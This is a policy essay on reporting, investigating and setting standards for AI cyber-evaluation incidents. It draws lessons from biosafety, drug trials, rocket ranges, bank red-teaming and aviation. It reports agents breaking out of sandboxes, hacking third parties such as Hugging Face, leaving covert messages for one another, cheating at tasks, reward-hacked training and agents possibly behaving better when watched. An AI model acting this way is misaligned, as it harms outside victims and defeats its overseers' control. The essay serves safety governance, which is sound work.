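An assessor inside a laboratory can learn about an accident by asking, but the people whose systems an agent broke into may never know unless the developer tells them. The last three of the ten US practices deal with this step. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, wants policymakers to tie cyber reporting rules to public policy purposes. That approach is useful here because victims, officials and other evaluators would each use a report differently.

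### Telling the people affected

A victim wants to shut the intruder out and find out what was lost. To do this, it needs the times and source addresses of the activity, the accounts and keys the agent used, a list of what the agent copied, and the name of someone to call. It needs these before it needs an explanation of why the model did it.

*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case of poor incident reporting. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. That was between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of the breach.

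Anthropic was quicker in July, when it took three days after finding the incidents to contact the organisations its models had attacked. Three days is therefore a practical deadline when the developer knows who the victims are. If it doesn't, for example because a malicious package ran on strangers' machines, it should tell the registry or hosting company, which may be able to reach the victims.

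A useful notice depends on good records, and the fifth US practice is to collect, keep and analyse evidence. This can clash with the advice to use single-use machines, because wiping a machine after a run also wipes the traces on it. Testers have to copy the network records, commands and transcripts to somewhere the agent can't reach before they destroy anything. A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping the copies, because Anthropic took at least six months to find its January incident, and a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none left to search.

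### What officials and other evaluators need

A government can notice when several companies have had the same accident, warn others, and tell the police when an intrusion they are investigating came from a test. CISA already accepts voluntary reports of cyber incidents, but it warns that these do not replace an organisation's other obligations, such as those to state agencies or the FBI. One accident can therefore require several notices.

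A broader federal reporting duty is coming under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, though key details were still uncertain in late September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). Reports under the Act may reveal little about AI tests, because the attacked organisation must file them, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

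Other evaluators mainly need to know the cause, described so that they can check their own systems for it. "Our test machines had an open route to the internet" is specific enough for an engineer to check, and it doesn't identify a victim. The Frontier Model Forum has a channel for developers to warn each other, but the slides from NIST's May workshop list only three kinds of information that members share: weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. A badly configured test range doesn't clearly fit any of these. The Forum should add such faults to what members share, since this one gave several developers' models access to the internet.

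The public can wait longer for a full account, but it needs to learn early that an accident happened. Otherwise people can't judge whether the company responded well, and victims the company has missed won't know to check their logs.

### Would the state laws have covered Hugging Face?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's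 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could compare a company's internal incident log with its reports to the state.

These deadlines apply only if an event counts as an incident. Booth reported in July that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because California and New York require a report only when an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy over $1 billion of property. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told him that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z for a final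 text that lets companies "hide events like this".

SB 53's definition is a little wider than that summary. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk (the one with the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds) actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

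Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause excludes evaluations designed to bring out deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. A state lawyer could argue that the agents were evading OpenAI's controls when they left one another messages on a service meant for software packages. OpenAI could reply that the agents misused the service without deceiving anybody, and that stealing test answers is far from a catastrophe. OpenAI would probably have the stronger argument, so Booth and Bores are right about the likely result, though the law is less clear than they suggest.

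Bores's comparison with the earlier bill also seems fair. The legislature's version covered a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed only whether the event was evidence of that greater risk.

A wider definition would not have brought news of the Hugging Face attack any sooner, because OpenAI published it the day after making the connection. It would have done more good if it had covered the earlier trouble inside OpenAI's own network. The deadlines would have fallen as follows:

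| What OpenAI's staff found | 72 hours | 15 days | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **27 June:** agents are moving further into the network | 30 June | 12 July | The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July |
| **5 July:** agents have taken over the package service | 8 July | 20 July | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
| **20 July:** OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face breach | 23 July | 4 August | OpenAI went public on 21 July |

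A report on 30 June could have prevented the attack, but only if an official had read it promptly and asked whether the tests were still running. The workshop slides caution against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so Hugging Face and Anthropic would have learned nothing from a report to the state alone.

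Another concern in the slides is that deadlines may be too short for thorough analysis. This is a good reason to allow more time for final reports, but a weak reason to delay first notices. OpenAI itself published its account of the breach in stages during July and August. The EU's code of practice also allows reporting in stages. It requires a first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, followed by updates and a final report.

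### Near-misses and severity

Reports of actual harm come too late to protect the first victim. Suppose a machine is online by mistake, and the agent running on it attacks an outsider in one run out of 50. A tester who reports the open connection as a near-miss on the first run will, on average, do so about 50 runs before the first attack. Near-misses are also easier to discuss, because there is no victim to compensate and at least one safeguard may have worked. Aviation has long collected reports of them for similar reasons.

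Counting near-misses would also show how dangerous a connected run is, which Anthropic's July figures could not. Six connected runs went wrong, which would be one in ten if 60 of its runs had a connection, but one in 1,000 if 6,000 did.

The drawback is that a large laboratory could produce thousands of near-misses a month, most of them trivial, and an agency that received each one separately would soon stop reading them. Companies could send routine cases in a quarterly summary and promptly report only those that could have done serious harm. They need a severity scale to tell the two apart, and no common one exists. NIST, NSA and CISA leave scoring to each organisation for now. NSA's announcement lists unsanctioned network activity, data theft and system compromise as possible results of a control incident, but does not rank them.

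Part of the difficulty is that damage and danger can diverge. Ordinary cybersecurity scales largely measure what happened to the target, but an agent that breaks out of its sandbox and harms nobody is still alarming. Two scores would capture this better than one. Harm to outsiders could run from 0 (none) through 1 (a nuisance) and 2 (stolen data or compromised systems) to 3 (injury or serious disruption). Loss of control could run from 0 (the agent stayed within its task) through 1 (one isolated action outside it) and 2 (repeated actions) to 3 (the agent broke through a barrier meant to hold it). Some of the 2026 cases might then score like this:

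| | Harm to outsiders | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's package service, June** | 0 | 3 |
| **Hugging Face, July** | 2 | 3 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7 at Irregular** | 2 | 2 |
| **AISI** | 1 | 2 |
| **Philadelphia police tip** | 1 | 1 |

A law that required reports only at the top level of harm would miss all five events. A law that required a report for a score of 3 in either column would cover both OpenAI events, including the first, when there was still time to prevent the second. Companies would be tempted to score themselves leniently, so CAISSI could publish worked examples and auditors could rescore a sample.

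NIST has been working on these basics since the spring. The announced aims of its May workshop included exploring how to define and classify AI incidents. The resulting report, IR 8621, appeared in early November and reflects participants' views on current practice and on gaps in preparedness and response. It covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to NIST's summary, future work includes monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents. All three were among the things that went wrong in the incidents disclosed over the summer, after the workshop.

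At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon set out NIST's plan for two lines of work, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. The second focused on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. A near-miss in a test is not an attack on AI and does no harm, so both lines could easily have left it out. The October practices put near-misses on the agenda, and NIST should keep them there when it updates its general guide.

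### Who should investigate

Developers currently largely control both the investigation and the public account. Even an honest company can describe its own accident incorrectly, as Anthropic did in the July account it later corrected.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September to create a federal Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson reports that the president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and that no more than three could be from one party. Its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. The board could subpoena witnesses and would also study weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation.

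Subpoena power would be the biggest difference between a board's investigation and the outside reviews of 2026. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI on terms the company had agreed to. A board could use subpoenas to question the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June and to obtain the messages they sent that day. It would also decide for itself when it had enough evidence.

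The board's scope may be too narrow. It would review agent-led hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near-misses in which a hack was "narrowly averted". A hack of Hugging Face might qualify, since the US government counts information technology as a critical sector, but a hack of a volunteer's small open-source project probably would not. The false police tip wasn't a hack, so the board would not review it. A machine left online by mistake, where the agent did nothing, is a near-miss under the October practices, but it is hardly a narrowly averted hack.

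A second proposal, a bill with support from both parties, would create a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on 18 November that lawmakers also want safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Establishing the board by law would give it some protection. An earlier panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was set up under an executive order and had no subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies.

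### Secrecy and liability

Companies have understandable reasons to say little after an incident, because a detailed report may show criminals how to break into a system and may help a victim sue.

A report can endanger security if it describes a flaw in software that other people use, but the company can report the accident without describing the flaw. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a problem before they publish the details, and a tester could do the same. The company should tell the victim at once and give other evaluators whatever they need to protect themselves, in confidence if necessary. Any delay should have an end date so that the company can't keep extending it.

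Liability is harder to deal with. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. This would give companies a strong reason to contain their tests, but it would also give an engineer who has just found a break-in a reason to consult a lawyer before notifying the victim. Markey's bill would partly solve this problem for investigations, because the board would work separately from regulators and would not assign fault or liability.

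The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was written to protect companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew the programme for ten years, citing AI threats among their reasons. Renewal would help a developer share the address an agent used or the malicious code it wrote, but it would help much less with sharing why staff ignored an alert, which is often the more useful lesson.

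The workshop slides also note that a company may stop sharing informal warnings if doing so accidentally triggers a formal duty to report. Lawmakers can avoid this by basing the duty on the event itself, whether or not the company has told anyone about it.

A sensible compromise would stop courts from using a company's incident report as evidence against it, but let a victim who sues use the underlying logs. Hugging Face could still prove what the agents took, and OpenAI's engineers could write candidly about what they had missed. The protection should be broadest for near-misses, because companies can most easily neglect to report those. A company should always have to tell victims, and should lose the protection if it reports late without good reason or knowingly leaves out important facts.

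## What do other dangerous tests teach?

For half a century, aviation has protected pilots who report their own near-misses, and other fields have tried most of the remaining parts of a process standard. Biologists handle live pathogens, drug companies give new compounds to healthy people, engineers launch rockets that could veer towards a town, and banks pay hackers to break into their systems. Most of these fields' rules followed an accident. The people who wrote them did not have to plan for a test subject that looks for ways around its limits, so every comparison with AI testing is imperfect.

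### Biosafety levels and the anthrax accident of 2014

Biosafety rules for genetic engineering trace back to 1974, when a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

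The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned this into guidelines in 1976. Since 1984 the standard US laboratory manual has set out four biosafety levels. Staff can work at an open bench at the lowest level, which covers microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. The highest level is for deadly agents that usually have no vaccine or treatment, and staff must wear sealed suits or handle the agents inside sealed cabinets.

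An institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other tie to the institution. The riskier experiments can't begin until the committee approves them. The biosafety manual is only advice, but separate federal law covers the most dangerous pathogens.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency that helps to write the manual, had a serious accident inside this system and published a frank account of it (CDC, 2014). On 5 June 2014, a scientist in a biosafety level 3 laboratory treated samples of eight dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, with chemicals meant to kill them. The laboratory was trying out a faster way to identify bacteria, and had borrowed the procedure from colleagues who used it on *Brucella*, which doesn't form tough spores as anthrax does. The colleagues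 recommended watching the test plates for 48 hours, but the scientist saw nothing growing after 24 and moved the samples to level 2 laboratories, where staff take fewer precautions.

The scientist had meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door, so the plates went back into the incubator. On 13 June a colleague found anthrax growing on one of them. CDC admits that nobody would have discovered the problem if the scientist had sterilised the plates as planned. In a later experiment, about one spore in 12,500 survived 24 hours of treatment. The agency thinks it extremely unlikely that any employee came into contact with live anthrax, and nobody is believed to have fallen ill.

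CDC mainly blames the lack of a written study plan that senior staff had reviewed. The laboratory did have an approval rule, adopted after it sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006, that required the lead scientist's signature before anyone shipped or transferred DNA from dangerous bacteria. Nobody followed it in 2014 because the samples were protein extracts. An approval rule for AI tests could easily fail in the same way if its drafters considered only the last accident. The rule would work better if it covered the hazard, such as any route by which an agent can send data out, whatever the test is for.

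AISI made a mistake similar to the laboratory's when it reused a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models. The laboratory also used virulent anthrax for a pilot experiment that would have worked just as well with a harmless strain. AI testers can apply that lesson by trying a new environment with an older, weaker model before they put the strongest one in it. A weak model won't find every security hole, but it will show whether the machine is online and whether the task can be solved.

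Nobody was clearly in charge of the response for the first week, and some scientists nearby learned of the accident when they saw colleagues closing laboratories. CDC then set stricter conditions for reopening than those for most of the AI restarts of 2026. The laboratory had to assess every member of staff, show that its new procedures worked for each type of material, and resolve every finding from CDC's own review and a separate Department of Agriculture inspection.

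The United States has no complete count of laboratory accidents, so it is hard to tell how well biosafety levels work. CDC knew of four other incidents like this one in the previous decade. A mix-up involving a dangerous strain of bird flu had happened earlier the same year, but CDC's leaders learned of it only while they were finishing the anthrax report. Still, a new employee can use the levels to find out quickly which room to work in, and an inspector can check the answer.

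Biosafety levels also depend on knowing the organism. Scientists have studied anthrax for well over a century, but no manual describes an untested model, which limits how closely a scheme such as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* can follow the levels. A model may also find flaws in its containment, which anthrax can't do. A cabinet that holds anthrax this year will hold it next year if somebody maintains the seals, but a sandbox that held last year's model may always have had a flaw that a newer model could find.

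### First-in-human drug trials

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to take TGN1412, an antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Their dose was about one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Staff dosed them roughly ten minutes apart, so most of them had received the drug before anyone could see how the first man would react. Within hours, all six became severely ill with what the trade journal Applied Clinical Trials describes as multi-organ failure. They survived, but waiting a few hours after the first dose would probably have spared the other five.

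European regulators published guidance the following year. The current version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human* (2017), recommends that one person receive a single dose before anyone else in the group. If the trial uses a placebo, another person may take the placebo at the same time. The researchers then wait and review everything they know about the first subject before dosing the rest. They repeat this at each higher dose.

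The stopping rules are the part most worth copying. Researchers must write them before the trial and make them unambiguous. For healthy volunteers, dosing stops at once if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe ones. The researchers may restart on their own authority only if their review finds that conditions they set in advance are met. Otherwise they need a formal amendment to the trial. They also can't repeat the dose that triggered the stop, though they may try a lower one.

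When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, a rule like that would have required it to run them at a smaller scale than before, perhaps with fewer agents or shorter runs. The repaired package service would then have been exposed to less agent activity.

Two smaller provisions would also suit AI tests. Researchers can extend a safety review beyond its planned length if the protocol allows it, but shortening one always requires an amendment, which protects the review from deadline pressure. They also judge whether exposure is too high by the most exposed individual rather than the group's average. AI testers should do the same, since a single agent did most of the damage to AISI's figures.

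The sponsor, usually a drug company, has to describe the risks and how it will handle them. National regulators and an ethics committee then decide whether the trial may begin. During the trial, a safety committee may control dose increases, and it has to put its conclusions in writing before each increase. The agency suggests that sponsors consider independent experts for this committee but doesn't require them.

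The evidence that these precautions work is mixed. Dosing one person first is close to common sense, and TGN1412 shows why. But in January 2016, nine years after the first guideline, a trial by the French company Biotrial killed one volunteer and put five others in hospital. These men had taken repeated doses over several days, so watching one person after one dose would not have caught the problem. The first man went into hospital on a Sunday evening, and staff still gave the others their next dose on Monday morning. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff also had a warning and carried on. In its 2017 revision of the guideline, the agency put much more emphasis on trials with several parts and on effects that appear late.

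A tester can limit the number of agents, their tools and their hours, but can't give a computer network one five-hundredth of a model. The first runs still have to be as long as the later ones, because Irregular's incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run.

The bigger difference is that AI agents can pass things on to later agents, while one drug volunteer's body can't pass anything on to the next. Agents did this at both OpenAI and AISI, so testers need to clear every shared service between stages. Drug volunteers also agree to take part, while most people at risk from a runaway agent don't know that a test is under way.

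### Rocket ranges and the officer who can end a flight

In May 1947, two German V-2 rockets strayed out of the US Army's test range at White Sands, New Mexico. Time reports that one landed three miles from the town of Alamogordo. The other landed in Mexico, four miles from the centre of Ciudad Juárez, and left a crater 24 feet deep. Nobody died, but the accidents caused considerable diplomatic embarrassment, and the Army told Herbert Karsch to find a way to keep its rockets inside the range.

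In Karsch's simple first system, two observers followed each rocket through telescopes, behind screens marked with curved lines. If the rocket crossed a line, Karsch could send a radio signal that cut off its fuel. A second signal, for worse cases, blew off its nose.

According to White Eagle Aerospace, a safety officer already had the power to destroy the rocket that hit Mexico, but a project scientist physically held the officer back. White Eagle gives no source, and its story fits poorly with Time's account, in which the Army asked for the system after the accident. But the pressure it describes is real enough, and someone who has spent years on a rocket shouldn't be the one to decide whether to destroy it.

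The US ranges separated responsibility for public safety from responsibility for the mission's success. The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) describes this arrangement at the two big Air Force ranges, in Florida and California. The commander of the Air Force wing that ran each range had full authority over public safety, and a chief of safety exercised it day to day. A commercial launch company was responsible for whether its mission succeeded. The safety staff had no role in that and only had to make sure that a failing flight could end without hurting anyone.

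They also had to keep the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public below one per 33,000 launches. The equipment that ends a flight had to have a reliability of 0.999 on the rocket and 0.999 on the ground, which together allow about one failure in 500.

The later Code of Federal Regulations (2011) kept the first figure, requiring an analysis that predicted 0.999 reliability at 95% confidence. The *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that the requirement now depends on what a failure could do. Engineers estimate the average number of people a foreseeable failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. If that number is above 0.01, an operator that relies on ending the flight needs a highly reliable system for doing so. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a reliability of 0.9 is enough, and below 0.001 the operator needs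 no such system.

Under the draft, engineers must also count the cut-off's reliability as zero if it can't survive the conditions in which it may have to work. This is a good rule for AI. A halt command that travels over a network the agent could take over should count for nothing in a safety case, however well it works under normal conditions.

AI developers could meet targets like these more easily than rocket engineers. Engineers can't destroy thousands of rockets in tests, so they build their case largely from tests of components. A developer can order a harmless agent to halt as often as it likes. If the halt works in 29 independent drills out of 29, the developer can be 95% confident that it works at least 90% of the time. To be equally confident that it works at least 99.9% of the time, the developer needs 2,995 drills without a failure, which a script could run over a few days. The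 drills have to vary, because halting the same idle agent 2,995 times would be little evidence that the halt works on agents that are busy.

The ranges have an excellent safety record, but it is weaker proof of safety than it looks. According to a summary from the National Academies, which published the study, 4,600 launches from the two ranges in 50 years did not kill or seriously injure any launch worker or member of the public. At the permitted limit, that many launches would cause only 0.14 casualties on average. Even if the true risk were 20 times the limit, there would still be about a 6% chance of no casualties. AI testers who cite a low number of incidents as evidence of safety have the same difficulty.

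An automatic cut-off can still take effect too late. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship went off course on its first full test flight. MyRGV, a Texas news site, quotes the FAA's finding that the automatic safety system issued its destruct command, but the rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay". Elon Musk put the delay at nearly a minute, according to Fortune (2023). The FAA (2023) listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. Closing the investigation did not clear SpaceX to fly, and the FAA told the company in a letter that it would have to apply for a licence change and show that it had carried out the corrective actions. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed for far longer in September 2026, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

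Range safety also shows how a standard can go wrong. The Air Force's rulebook had grown to more than 18,000 requirements by Lockheed Martin's estimate, and the company had to address 10,778 of them one by one for its Atlas V rocket. It paid $300,000 to requalify antennas of a design that had flown for nearly 30 years, and the range approved them unchanged. The eastern and western ranges did not share a rulebook until 1995. The maker of the Pegasus rocket had already launched it many times from the western range but spent about $1 million and more than six months on certification for the eastern one.

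The National Research Council advised the Air Force to state what a system must achieve and move particular designs into a separate handbook of accepted solutions. A standard for AI tests could likewise require that an agent be unable to send data to an unlisted address, with a handbook describing current ways to prevent this. The Pegasus case also supports having a common standard, because without one a contractor may have to prove to every customer that the same sandbox is safe.

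In some respects, a rocket is easier to monitor than an AI evaluation. It flies alone for a few minutes, and the safety officer can see when it strays off course. An evaluation may involve dozens of agents working for days, and an agent that has left its assigned target can look much like one that is still doing its job.

### Hackers in live banks

The nearest match to a cyber evaluation is threat-led penetration testing, in which skilled hackers attack a bank's live systems with its permission. Regulators feared that a successful attack on one large bank could spread through the payment system. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for national schemes. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by regulators to undergo such tests,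 normally at least every three years.

In a test, the bank and the authority first agree on which critical functions the hackers may attack, and the bank's board or an equivalent body approves the scope. A threat-intelligence firm then studies who would plausibly attack this bank and how. The hackers, known as the red team, use that research to attack the bank's live systems. Under the EU rules, the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

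Most of the bank's staff, including the people who defend its network, don't know about the test. A small control team inside the bank manages the risks, stays in contact with the hackers, and can suspend the test if it threatens data or services. If the defenders spot the intrusion and are about to call the police, somebody on the control team can quietly step in, whereas Hugging Face's staff had nobody like that to turn to.

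Afterwards the hackers and the defenders go through the attack together, the bank writes a plan for fixing what they found, and the authority attests that the test met the requirements. The authority's test managers follow the work from the start, but the authority doesn't do the hacking.

DORA also requires testers to have a good reputation, proven expertise, and either certification from an accreditation body or adherence to a formal code of conduct. They must carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. No comparable requirements exist for firms that run AI agents against simulated companies. An insurer would have good reason to ask whether the test machines were connected to the internet, since it would have to pay if someone had made a mistake about the connection.

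TIBER-EU also has a clever way to handle impossible tasks. Hackers in these tests try to capture agreed flags, much as agents do in ExploitGym. When they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or a foothold inside the network, so they can move to the next stage. The report records the help, so it doesn't distort the result. An evaluator could give similar help to an agent that had failed at one step for an hour. The agent would have less reason to look for another way in, and the evaluator would learn something about the later steps.

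Banks and regulators keep the results confidential, so outsiders can't judge the schemes well. The tests evidently find real problems, since the general themes the Bank of England publishes include recurring weaknesses in basics such as passwords and access rights. There is no good public tally of how often the tests cause problems, but regulators would hardly have made them compulsory if testers regularly knocked banks offline.

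Bank tests don't show that AI agents should attack live systems too. A bank test uses trusted hackers to measure the bank's defences, and only the real systems have the real weaknesses. A cyber evaluation measures the attacker, which is the AI agent, and for that an old version of a program on an isolated machine is usually good enough.

The hackers also have reasons to behave well that don't apply to a model. A hacker who strayed into another company's network could lose their career and face prosecution. Agents also work faster. EU rules require the hackers to report on their progress at least once a week, and an agent taking three actions a minute would take about 30,000 in that time.

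DORA also addresses the problem of suppliers who haven't consented. It includes them in the test if they support the functions under attack, and it requires the bank to secure their cooperation. An AI developer that wants a consenting live target would also have to secure the cooperation of each supplier involved.

### Aviation's confidential reports and Boeing's self-approval

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

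The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts remove identifying details before sharing the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

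The scheme has collected more than two million reports. NASA warns that they can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better engines, instruments and training all helped, and nobody can isolate how much the scheme contributed. Its value is easier to see in particular cases, such as when several crews describe the same confusing chart and somebody redraws it.

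For AI, the most useful part may be the choice of who receives the reports. NIST can't fine anyone, which is a weakness if it has to enforce a standard but would be an advantage if it collected reports of near-misses. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because a report about a frontier model in a large research cluster could come from only a handful of companies, while a pilot's report could come from any of many thousands of pilots. Hiding the reporter's name therefore won't be enough protection. Pilots can also report their own mistakes, but an agent that broke a rule can't be relied on to report it, so the engineers who read its logs have to.

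Aviation also provides the best-known warning about letting a company approve its own work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's approval to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check everything. But during development Boeing made the software much more powerful, letting it move the tail 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA was not properly aware of how the software worked. The approval process had not kept up with the change. AI testers change their set-ups far more often than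 Boeing changed its aircraft, so they have an even greater need for approvals that lapse with each change.

The delegates were also under pressure. They worked for Boeing, which had a schedule to meet, and 39% of those who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 said they had perceived undue pressure, according to a 2020 House committee report.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first. An independent regulator can make the same mistake as a company's on-call staff, which is a good reason to set the conditions for stopping before anyone is under pressure to continue.

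Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in 2020, but the FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it, and the law forbids the company to interfere with them. AI developers have less oversight than Boeing did. No regulator has delegated authority to them, and they approve their own tests because nobody else does. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are more independent than Boeing's delegates because they have other employers, but they are there only because the developers invited them.

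### Which elements carry over

The anonymous OpenAI staff member who spoke to Booth said "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". This basic difficulty affects rules that govern people the least. A safety officer can be independent, and engineers can learn from a near-miss, whether the test involves a rocket or an AI agent.

Rules that rely on the test subject staying the same need more work before they can be applied to AI. A healthy first volunteer gives a drug company some reassurance, because being first doesn't change how the volunteer's body responds to the drug. An AI agent may recognise that it is in a small, closely watched trial and behave better than it will later. Hazard levels have a similar weakness, which is why the containment scale worked out earlier gives an untested model the top score for capability.

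| Element | Where it is used | Does it carry over? | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Graded hazard levels** | Biosafety, rocket ranges | Partly | Testers must set the level again for each new model and each change in access, and start high |
| **Independent stop authority** | Rocket ranges, bank tests | Yes | The halt has to work from somewhere the agent can't reach, at any hour |
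| **Staged exposure** | Drug trials | Partly | Early good behaviour proves less, and testers must clear anything the first agents left behind |
| **Accredited testers** | Bank tests | Partly | Accreditation covers the people who build and watch the test, so the network has to restrain the agent |
| **Incident learning** | Aviation | Yes | Logs have to replace the pilot's own account, and a few large companies can't stay anonymous |

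## What are the strongest objections, and do they hold?

Many security engineers doubt that AI testing needs rules of its own, and if it doesn't, borrowing them from drug trials and rocket ranges makes no sense. Other critics accept the need but expect a standard to go out of date quickly, or to burden careful testers while careless ones ignore it.

### Would ordinary security rules have been enough?

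Marius Horatau, a security engineer, makes the best case that they would. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), Horatau points out that engineers have struggled with leaky sandboxes for more than 30 years. Designers of modern web browsers, for example, assume hostile code will eventually escape its sandbox, so they put more barriers and monitoring behind it. OpenAI told agents trained to exploit flaws to be persistent, and gave them a shared service with a route to the internet. Horatau thinks most of what OpenAI presents as the models' ability came from the models and a badly designed environment together.

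Others said much the same within days of the announcement. Dan Guido, founder of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the incident a containment failure with the safety features turned off, according to *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, who said the agent had cheated at its assigned job but had "not gone rogue". In September, *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026) blamed the recent AI breakouts in general on flawed evaluations.

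If the objectors are right, testers could simply follow a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for managing information security. Doing so would have helped a good deal. Its usual controls, which include separate accounts, divided networks and configuration checks, would have ruled out the login that many OpenAI jobs shared and probably caught the open connection at Irregular. Organisations that follow the standard must also reassess their risks at planned intervals and after significant changes. AISI might have reconsidered its internet access in time if it had counted each new model as a significant change.

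But ISO 27001 mainly protects an organisation's own information, and most of the victims in 2026 were third parties. It doesn't require testers to check that a task can be solved, or that a prompt describes the network correctly. It also offers little guidance when alarming activity resembles the assigned work. In an ordinary company, an unexplained attack inside the network is reason enough to act, but on 27 June OpenAI's responders traced one to a hacking test and let the test continue.

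Security rules that would have prevented some of the accidents already existed, but the testers did not apply them properly, which is a reason to require someone to check that testers apply them. Horatau and the others are right about many of the causes, and their argument is a good reason to keep an AI standard short. It could refer to existing security controls and add only what they lack.

### Do better sandboxes only postpone the problem?

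METR's Ajeya Cotra expects agents with the same motives to keep getting better at finding holes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports her view. It reports that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The training had rewarded some of the cheating.

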